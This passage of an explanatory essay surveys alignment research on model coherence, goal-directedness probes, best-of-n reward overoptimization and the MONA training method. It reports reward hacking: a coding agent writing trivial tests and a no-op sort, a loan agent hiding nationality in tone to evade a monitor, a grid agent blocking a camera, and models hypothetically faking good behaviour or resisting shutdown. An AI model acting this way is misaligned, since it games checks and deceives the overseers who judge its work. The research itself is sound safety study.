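where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A sets the curvature. The surface curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest, like a long, narrow valley. A real optimizer generated 20,000 paths of 4,096 equal steps. Transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict the next step from the current position, with all the numbers written out as digits. Each model then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

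Error-incoherence rose along the path, and bias fell faster than variance as models got larger. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps. If that held generally, it would count against Soares's view that competence generalizes further than goals.

This experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim. RobertM objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from pursuing a different goal. Every training path also led to the same lowest point, so the models had no other goal to learn. The variance also differs from that in the other experiments. Because the models always wrote the most probable digit, a given starting point always produced the same path, so the variance must come from differences between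 starting points.

### Is this the coherence that risk arguments mean?

RobertM mainly objects to the word "coherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as extremely incoherent, but its errors would be tiny, and it could still competently pursue a harmful goal. A rock, which always does the same thing, would score as highly coherent. A commenter on RobertM's post adds that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors varies its moves from game to game, which the measure could treat as incoherence.

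One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely. The researchers had first called it "incoherence" and renamed it "error-incoherence" in the revised paper.

David Johnston defends the measure's relevance in the same discussion. A competent system with a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, because it knows which action serves that goal. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin failed like this, and so did the language models that learned to choose option A. If capable models fail in scattered ways instead, that is some evidence against their being competent systems with wrong goals, though Johnston considers it very weak.

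The defence works only on tasks where a wrong goal would change the answer. A model that secretly wanted more computing power would have no particular reason to get a chemistry question wrong. It might also behave well in tests to avoid correction, so that researchers would measure only its ordinary mistakes. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between the training objective and the intended one. They expect that when developers do specify the objective badly, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve.

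Risk arguments are mostly about how a model's choices in different situations fit together, and repeating one question can't show that. A model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and give the same three answers every time. Its answers would have zero variance, but no stable ranking could explain them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a related rule: if a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every model tested broke this rule on every dataset, by more than random variation around a single ranking could explain.

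Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, measured coherence across choices with reasoning on and off. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before. One might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. The model chose between each statement and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If its preferences were coherent, it would choose the ladder's statement at least as often at each higher step. The table shows how often the whole sequence met this condition.

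| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every model size, although the largest model did worse than the middle one. By this test, reasoning makes preferences considerably more coherent. This result differs from the one about errors and is more closely related to arguments about risk.

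A model fails the test if the rate at which it chooses the ladder's statement drops even from 50 to 48 percent at a single step, but a model that always chooses that statement passes. Reasoning might therefore raise the score partly by making a model more decisive. The test also covers only what a model says it prefers, and an agent may act differently when it has a task to finish.

### Newer models

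The models Hägele and colleagues tested are now well over a year old. Later studies have measured consistency in newer models, but most did not separate bias from variance.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents tasks in unfamiliar software and ran each task five times. The standard deviation between runs of the same task averaged 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra (47 compared with 36), but earned it on all five runs for fewer tasks (9 compared with 15). Two models of similar overall strength can thus differ greatly in how much their scores vary between runs.

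More capable models are not reliably more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so again, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their attempts vary. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier systems were about equally consistent in how they worked on easy, medium and hard tasks. It also found that an agent can behave consistently when it retries one task but very differently from one task to the next.

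The link between long reasoning and failure may also be changing. *HyperLogic* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in Chinese, found that on the hardest third of problems, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote about 73,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) before a correct answer and 9,500 before a wrong one. Several other models wrote more before wrong answers on easy problems but more before correct answers on harder ones. These figures measure accuracy, not scatter, but they show that a long trace is not generally a sign of failure.

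### Reading plans inside a grid-world agent

We can't tell from consistency between attempts whether a model is following a plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

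It mostly behaved as one would expect of an agent pursuing the goal. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model was also drawn to useless keys. When the grid had no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67 percent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated task didn't fully override this association.

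They then trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. Before the model reasoned, a probe identified about 75 percent of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed grid. Some would be right by chance, since more than one move is often optimal, but many of the mistakes may reflect an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

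After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell to 60 percent. To see how the model's plans had changed, the researchers trained another probe to predict its next ten moves all at once. This probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time from activations after reasoning, compared with 41.5 percent from activations before. Activations after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but activations before reasoning were better for five or more.

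The researchers interpret this as a shift from a broad view of the route towards choosing the next action. That would fit the four-in-a-row players, whose reasoning mostly served to judge the next move. But the evidence about long plans is thin. Even before reasoning, the probe got the first five moves right in only 7.3 percent of the test runs, or about 22 of 300. Random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time, but paths through a grid often continue in a straight line, so a probe could beat random guessing without detecting a plan.

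The plan may also have moved out of the few activations that the probe reads, since a model that has written out its route can look back at the text instead of keeping the whole route there. This agent also chose again after every step, so it could lose a distant part of its plan and still reach the goal, like the corridor agent that discarded each plan after one move.

The researchers also did not show that the model uses the information they decoded. When they replaced activations to make the model act as if the agent or the goal were elsewhere, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, at particular places in the text. Editing single layers at the places they had probed had no effect.

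### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that any measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model of an agent fits its behaviour, so they would doubt that better probes could settle the matter.

Their main example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. A common approach counts the mouse as goal-directed if assuming that it is trying to reach the cheese predicts its moves well. But many different goals predict the same path through the maze. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger, and it may want the cheese now or be content to claim it later. More detailed goals can be added without end. If another mouse is after the same cheese, each has to anticipate what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible.

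They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't remove the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks and used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese even if it knows only that it is looking for something yellow.

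Competing descriptions can indeed fit the same behavior, as seeking the coin and running right did in the original CoinRun levels. But moving the coin distinguished the two, and the result did not depend on which description the researchers preferred. The useless key provided a similar test for GPT-OSS-20B, since an agent that cared only about reaching the goal square would have had no reason to go out of its way for the key.

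Such experiments can't single out one true goal, because more than one description of the goal will always fit the results. This matters for predicting behaviour only if those descriptions imply different actions in a situation the agent may face. For example, whether the mouse would accept goat's cheese matters only if it might be offered some.

The classifier's failure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Networks can perform the same task with very different weights, so comparing raw weights across separately trained networks is a particularly hard way to find a goal. The grid-world researchers compared activations within a single model, and could usually tell roughly where it represented the goal square. This shows that the model had information about the goal square, but not that reaching it was the model's goal.

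Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. But they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without naming a goal in advance. This would help researchers find behaviour they hadn't thought to test for, although they would still have to decide what the agent was persisting in.

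## Choosing the best of many answers by a learned score

When a language model answers the same prompt many times, a developer can average the answers for a steadier result or try to keep only the best one. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers independently, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The reward model is the evaluator, and it has usually been trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

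Best-of-n is a broad search with almost no depth. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, distinguish parallel scaling, in which a model writes many answers side by side, from serial scaling, in which it writes one much longer answer. Best-of-n uses only parallel scaling, so no answer builds on another. It also doesn't simulate what would happen after the user received an answer.

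This simplicity makes best-of-n a clean test of what more search does to an imperfect evaluator. There is no world model to make errors, and the model that writes the answers stays the same as n grows, so if the chosen answers get worse, the cause must be the evaluator's errors. KataGo's evaluator failed when an opponent steered the game into positions it misjudged. Best-of-n can expose such errors without an opponent, because picking the highest score favours answers the evaluator overrates.

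### The true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first carefully measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge so many answers would have taken too much labour, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then picked the answers that the smaller models scored highest and checked those answers' gold scores.

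As the number of answers (n) grew, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers call this overoptimization.

They measured selection pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the distribution of winners has moved from the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-n it is

ln n − (n−1)/n

To derive this formula, let u be the share of all possible answers that a given answer outscores. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by n·u^(n−1), and the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners. Since ln u averages −1/n among the winners, the divergence equals the formula above. The formula is exact if answers never repeat or tie, and is otherwise an upper bound, which is how *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) presents it.

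If d is the square root of the pressure, the winner's gold score fits

R = d·(α − β·d)

where R is 0 for an unselected answer and its unit is the standard deviation of gold scores. The constant α describes how fast selection helps at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, where the pressure is four times as high. The table applies the law to two invented reward models, both with α = 1.

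| Answers (n) | Pressure | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

Selection pressure grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of answers, so with a fairly good reward model n can be very large before selection does serious harm. Gao and colleagues chose the law after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

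Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked under more selection. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When a larger language model wrote the answers, selection improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same amount of selection. Training the language model by reinforcement learning against the same reward models took much more divergence to produce the same rise and fall in the gold score, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

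The gold scores also came from a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the judgements people give and what they really want. That gap could make overoptimization worse in practice.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring answer is then usually fairly good, with an error that happened to raise its score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value.

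If quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.5, half from quality and half from error. With 1,000 answers the average is 4.6, again split equally. The reward model overrates the winner by more as the number of answers grows, but the winner's quality also keeps improving. Errors like these never make selection harmful, so they can't explain the fall.

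Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may have learned to reward length. Heavy selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. The fall is therefore a failure of generality, because the selected answer is outside the range in which the evaluator is accurate.

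Best-of-n limits this damage because it can only return answers that the language model would sometimes write anyway. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that the chance of finding a rare answer that exploits the reward model depends on that answer's probability and on n. If one answer in 10,000 is an exploit, the chance of drawing at least one is 0.16 percent with 16 draws, about 10 percent with 1,000, and nearly 100 percent with 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update can make the exploit more common.

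### When the fall begins

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how answer quality changes among the highest scores. With 64 answers to choose from, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1 percent of scores, a region that hardly affects a reward model's average accuracy.

If errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, more answers always help. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in the Laplace distribution, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are not much rarer than large ones, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the highest-scoring answer eventually becomes no better than a random one. It can become worse than random if the reward model's errors vary most for bad answers.

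Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out that last case for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the right answers beats the highest among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, and the right answers have the higher average μ_c but the smaller standard deviation σ_c. Small samples then favour the right answers, but in large samples the wrong answers, with average μ_w and standard deviation σ_w, produce the most extreme scores. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

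n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the averages differ by 1, n* is about 23 when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, and about 270,000 when they are 1 and 1.2. So a small change in the spread of the scores can determine whether anyone sees the fall.

Studies may disagree about how common the fall is because a test with 32 answers would miss a fall that starts at 500. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all on a programming task. One reward model's results peaked at two answers, and three others made results worse as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from. Yano and colleagues, who had 10,000 answers per problem, found that right answers scored higher on average but wrong answers' scores often varied more, a pattern that eventually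 produces a fall.

In the data of Gui and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy at ranking ordinary answers predicted which combinations would fail about as well as a measure based only on the highest scores did. In theory, a reward model could rank ordinary answers well and still be unreliable on the answers it scores highest, but so far accuracy and reliability under selection have mostly occurred together.

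### Stopping early and distrusting unusual answers

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling near n*, the number of answers at which true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues find n* from a sample of answers whose true quality is known. Yano and colleagues do without such a sample. They fit two bell curves to the scores as they arrive, treat the higher one as the scores of the right answers, and stop once n passes their estimate of n*. Where more answers would have made the result worse, this method beat ordinary best-of-n with fewer answers.

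As the number of answers n grows, the average quality of the top-scoring answer can change direction more than once. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it can do so at most once, which would make the peak easy to recognise, but this is too strong. Gui and colleagues prove only that it can't change direction more often than the curve relating quality to score rank. For example, suppose an answer at rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has quality u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The winner's average quality rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, and then climbs towards 1, so anyone who stopped at the first peak would miss most of the gain.

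Another remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold. They propose a method that keeps the choice close to what the language model ordinarily writes, and its performance provably doesn't decline as n grows. Sriraman and Block reply that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already optimal if the aim is to win pairwise comparisons, which is how people usually judge chatbots. They agree that too large an n worsens results, and offer a variant that prevents this.

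Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that staying close to ordinary answers also rules out unusually good ones. In their method, called caution, a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction for an answer is far off, the answer is probably atypical, so the method lowers its score. They trained this network only on answers to the school maths problems in GSM8K, but also tested the method on harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

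| How the method chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline. On the two unfamiliar tests, though, choosing the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model, with or without caution. Knowing where an evaluator is unreliable can prevent harm, but it doesn't make the evaluator better at judging those cases.

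### When means count as ends

A learned score can also mislead an agent even when every score is accurate. People often choose things for their consequences. Someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for their health, and an assistant that learns from this choice may conclude that vegetables are good in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight mistake of this kind can ruin an agent's behaviour.

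Their example has three situations, which we can call waiting, the means and the end. At each step, an agent that tries to leave waiting has a small probability ε of reaching the means. There it can stay or move on to the end, after which it has to go back to waiting. Waiting gives a reward of 0, the means gives −1, and the end gives a large reward M. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

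With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, almost all spent waiting, and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. The table adds the exact value of each situation, which is how much more total reward an agent can expect from there than from waiting. The last column is a faulty reward made of 97 percent true reward and 3 percent value.

| Situation | True reward | Value | Faulty reward |
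|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The means | −1 | 97 | 1.9 |
| The end | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The fault is easy to miss because the faulty reward still ranks the end far above the means. But under this reward, staying at the means earns 1.9 per step, compared with about 1 for a full round. An agent that maximizes it therefore stays at the means forever and loses 1 per step in true reward, the worst possible average. With these numbers, mixing just over 2 percent of value into the reward is enough to cause this.

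The means is correctly valued at 97, almost as much as the end, because the end is one step away. A one-step agent at the means adds its true reward of −1 to the value of the next situation. That gives 96 for staying and 98 for moving on, so it moves on. In the formula for lookahead, the evaluator's score likewise counts only once, where the simulation stops. Harm arises when the agent treats that score as a reward at every step, because it is then rewarded repeatedly for the same future success.

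More lookahead makes this worse. Suppose an agent treats the values as rewards and ignores everything beyond its simulation. At depth 1, it still moves from the means to the end, because that earns 99 instead of 97. At depth 2, staying for one step and then moving earns 196, while moving at once earns 99 and then nothing. So the agent stays, and it makes the same choice each time it replans. In the earlier error bound, depth reduced the harm from a bad evaluator, but here each extra step adds another score to the total. MONA, a training method that looks one step ahead and relies on a far-sighted judge, avoids adding up scores.

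Common methods of learning a reward can produce this confusion. They show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assume that people choose the clip with more reward. If people also consider what each clip is likely to lead to, the learned reward will include value. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward becomes the value function, up to a constant. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder.

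The researchers also imagine an agent that people want to shut down. Steps towards shutdown would then have value, and an agent rewarded for those steps could keep running to repeat them. This differs from the familiar argument that an agent will resist shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve its goal.

The danger is greatest when the end is hard to repeat but a means to it is easy to repeat. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of slight confusion is probably too strict for real cases. The ladder shows that the pattern can occur in practice, but not how often. Best-of-n largely avoids this problem because it uses each answer's score only once.

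One way to keep value out of the reward is to learn the two separately. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a method that does this by assuming people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last situation. Designers who want to reward progress can also give reward for changes in value, an approach Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. In the example, the agent would receive 97 on reaching the means, 2 more on reaching the end, and −99 on returning to waiting. Staying at the means would bring no extra reward, and the added rewards would sum to zero over a full round, so the true reward would again decide what the agent does.

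## MONA: training that looks one step ahead and relies on a far-sighted judge

As the three-situation example showed, an agent that treats values as rewards can still act well if it looks only one step ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training AI systems to be this short-sighted, using a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Training rewards the agent only for its current step, and a judge who considers the long-term consequences decides how good that step is. If the judge understands enough, this combines a very short lookahead with a general evaluator.

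Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, developed MONA to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. MONA targets hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later doing something the sensor would have detected. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. That stops working if an agent finds strategies that people can't recognise as bad.

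### The term that MONA removes

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would rate highest on reflection, and contrasts it with an agent that maximizes a measure of how good the outcome is. For example, an approval-directed Go program would play the moves its operator thought best, even if the operator was a weak player, whereas an ordinary Go program plays the moves most likely to win.

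Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* similarly argues for breaking tasks into reasoning steps that people can understand and supervise directly. MONA restricts which rewards can influence which steps, but it doesn't require the reasoning within a step to be understandable.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training looks for the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + γ·V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and V is the value function. MONA removes the second term and puts the judge's approval, A, in its place:

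r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Both V and A can reflect the distant future, but V depends on the rewards that the agent's later actions bring, while A depends on what the judge predicts without seeing the result. If an odd first step leads to a high reward on the second, training on V reinforces the odd step whether or not anyone understands why it worked. Training on A reinforces a preparatory step only if the judge can see how it would help.

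Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the judge is perfect, meaning that A is the exact value of the next situation. The reason is the same as for a one-step agent with exact scores. If A is instead the value of letting some expert take over after this step, the agent earns at least as much reward on average as the expert would, so MONA can do better than imitation.

The one-step limit applies only to training, so the model may still reason many steps ahead if that helps it find a step the judge approves of.

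### What the agents learned in three tasks

In two of the tasks, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA. Both versions received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced the first step.

One task was to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting this gap. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward, but its programs did better on high-quality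 held-out tests.

The other task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The agent first rewrote each application and then decided using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the researchers' synthetic data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality always did. With a reward of +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

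The ordinary agent scored higher than that, and the monitor almost never objected. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing the nationality on applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent's score of about 0.4.

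The penalty for mentioning nationality is probably not why the agent hid it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality even though mentioning it was rewarded. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

### Lengthening the horizon in a grid world

The remaining task, Camera Dropbox, takes more steps. An agent on a small grid with two boxes earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. It is meant to deliver only one box, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can deliver both. If the intended route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20, the total rewards are 0.94 and 1.80, so an agent that maximizes total reward blocks the camera.

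For MONA, the researchers based approval on how valuable each situation would be to an agent that delivers one box and stops. A detour towards the camera only delays that delivery, so it got less approval, and the one-step agent delivered a single box as intended.

The researchers then trained agents with longer horizons. The objective in this case has the form of the lookahead formula, with several steps of reward followed by one approval score. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The horizon could safely be longer if blocking the camera took more boxes. Developers usually won't know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

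A shorter horizon isn't always safer, and a longer one doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent loses 91, because the choice that looks best over two steps turns out badly on the third. A one-step agent may also take the first step of a long hack because that step happens to look good on its own. Farquhar and colleagues argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, and that harmful plans that look good to people are hard to find by accident.

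### What a judge can't approve

MONA keeps an agent from learning strategies that people don't understand, whether those strategies are bad or good. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, since a human judge wouldn't have seen its value.

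Steven Byrnes thinks this kind of training would sacrifice far more than a few strokes of genius. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which Byrnes wrote before the MONA paper and later retitled, describes an AI system designing an airplane. The system proposes asking a supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its bolts. To know whether this is the most useful next step, the judge would need to understand the design almost as well as the system does. The judge also can't tell whether the system already has the information. Byrnes doubts that such a system could achieve anything significant, but says his doubt depends on assumptions about future AI that may not hold for language models.

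*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) supports the point about context. It shows that agents that add up rewards for individual steps choose the wrong action whenever a worse action gets the higher total. Scores based only on the latest event can cause this, because they may leave out earlier evidence that changes what an action is worth.

Farquhar and colleagues answer that judging a plan is easier than devising one, and that a judge can spend much longer on a plan than the agent did. During training, a judge could commission a research project on a single step. The agent could also explain its reasons, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the judge. Farquhar and colleagues nonetheless advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor well enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account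 of its safety plans, lists this kind of training as an option and notes the loss of performance.

### When the judge looks at results

Judging a step by its actual outcome can undo the protection, although it is easier than predicting the outcome. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the judge's prediction with an actual result. A fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the agent's approval depended on whether that decision was right. Although training still covered only one step, the agent learned to signal nationality through tone because the copy responded to it.

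The more approval depends on outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the safest version, the judge approves a step only if it would help the judge, rather than the agent, finish the task. The main experiments use a slightly less strict version, in which the judge predicts how useful the step will be to the agent. At the other extreme, the judge waits for the real outcome and calculates approval from it, which gives the agent the same incentives as ordinary training.

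Even a prediction can let hacks through if it is too accurate. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market on the loan agent's reward. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the judge would approve the summary without learning why the forecast was high.

### When the agent already has plans of its own

MONA removes one reason for an agent to learn multi-step hacks, but an agent may have others. Its earlier training may have given it long-term aims, and it could choose steps that win approval now and serve those aims later. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Richard Ngo, who argued that a model may learn to plan for itself even if its training is short-sighted.

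MONA can also remove an existing habit. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned this about as quickly as a new agent learned the intended behaviour. But this agent kept blocking the camera during training, and each step towards doing so lost approval. An agent that behaved well until it had a better opportunity would give the judge nothing to disapprove of.

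Byrnes argues that MONA could itself produce long-term aims. The judge cares about consequences, so an agent has to predict them to predict what the judge will approve of, and it may come to want some of them for their own sake. Training would correct the agent whenever it gave up approval now for something later. But as long as seeking approval and seeking those consequences lead to the same actions, training can't separate the two aims, just as the original CoinRun levels couldn't separate going for the coin from going for the right-hand wall.

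Byrnes still agrees that the method solves a narrower problem, in which an agent gains a little power unnoticed, earns more reward as a result, and so learns to seek more power. Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the idea Byrnes was discussing, claims little more. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he hopes only that unintended behaviour may not appear if training never specifically reinforces it, even where the agent has the opportunity.

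### When the judge approves of the wrong thing

A short horizon does nothing to correct a judge's goal. For any approval function A, we can define a reward

R(s, a) = A(s, a) − γ·max A(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next situation. Rearranged, this is the Bellman equation with A as the exact value of each action. A far-sighted agent that maximizes R over the long run therefore makes the same choices as a one-step agent that maximizes A. If the judge approves of acquiring money because money is useful for almost any task, the one-step agent will learn to acquire it.

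MONA's advantage is that the judge must endorse each step towards such a goal. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that their agent has a reason to influence its current reward and approval but not later ones. The agent may therefore try to mislead the judge about the present step. Heavy training against a judge's scores can also favour steps that the judge overrates. But training gives the agent no reason to use the present step to make the judge easier to mislead on the next.

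The researchers reply that the steps should be small enough to judge accurately, and that MONA should be combined with better methods of judging. In the programming task, for example, an agent could cheat in one step by listing the expected answers inside its program. MONA doesn't discourage this, but anyone reading the program could see it.

In practice, most judges would be learned models. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a learned judge in the grid world. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. The table compares Heath's best result with the figures for neural-network agents in the data released with MONA.

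| Training | Blocked the camera and delivered both boxes | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an exact judge | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned judge | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned judge never hacked, but it also rarely succeeded at anything. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, and that with longer training it could learn either to do the task properly or to hack.

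## Which risk arguments need full search

MONA keeps training from rewarding harmful multi-step plans, so its value depends on whether harm would come from such plans. Three influential arguments about AI risk are easiest to picture if the harm does come from them. The first is about trained models that search for ways to achieve a goal their developers didn't intend, the second is about agents that seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and the third is about models that behave well during training so that they can gain power afterwards. An agent capable of full search would fit all three, but much of each argument still applies to real agents.

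### Trained models with goals of their own

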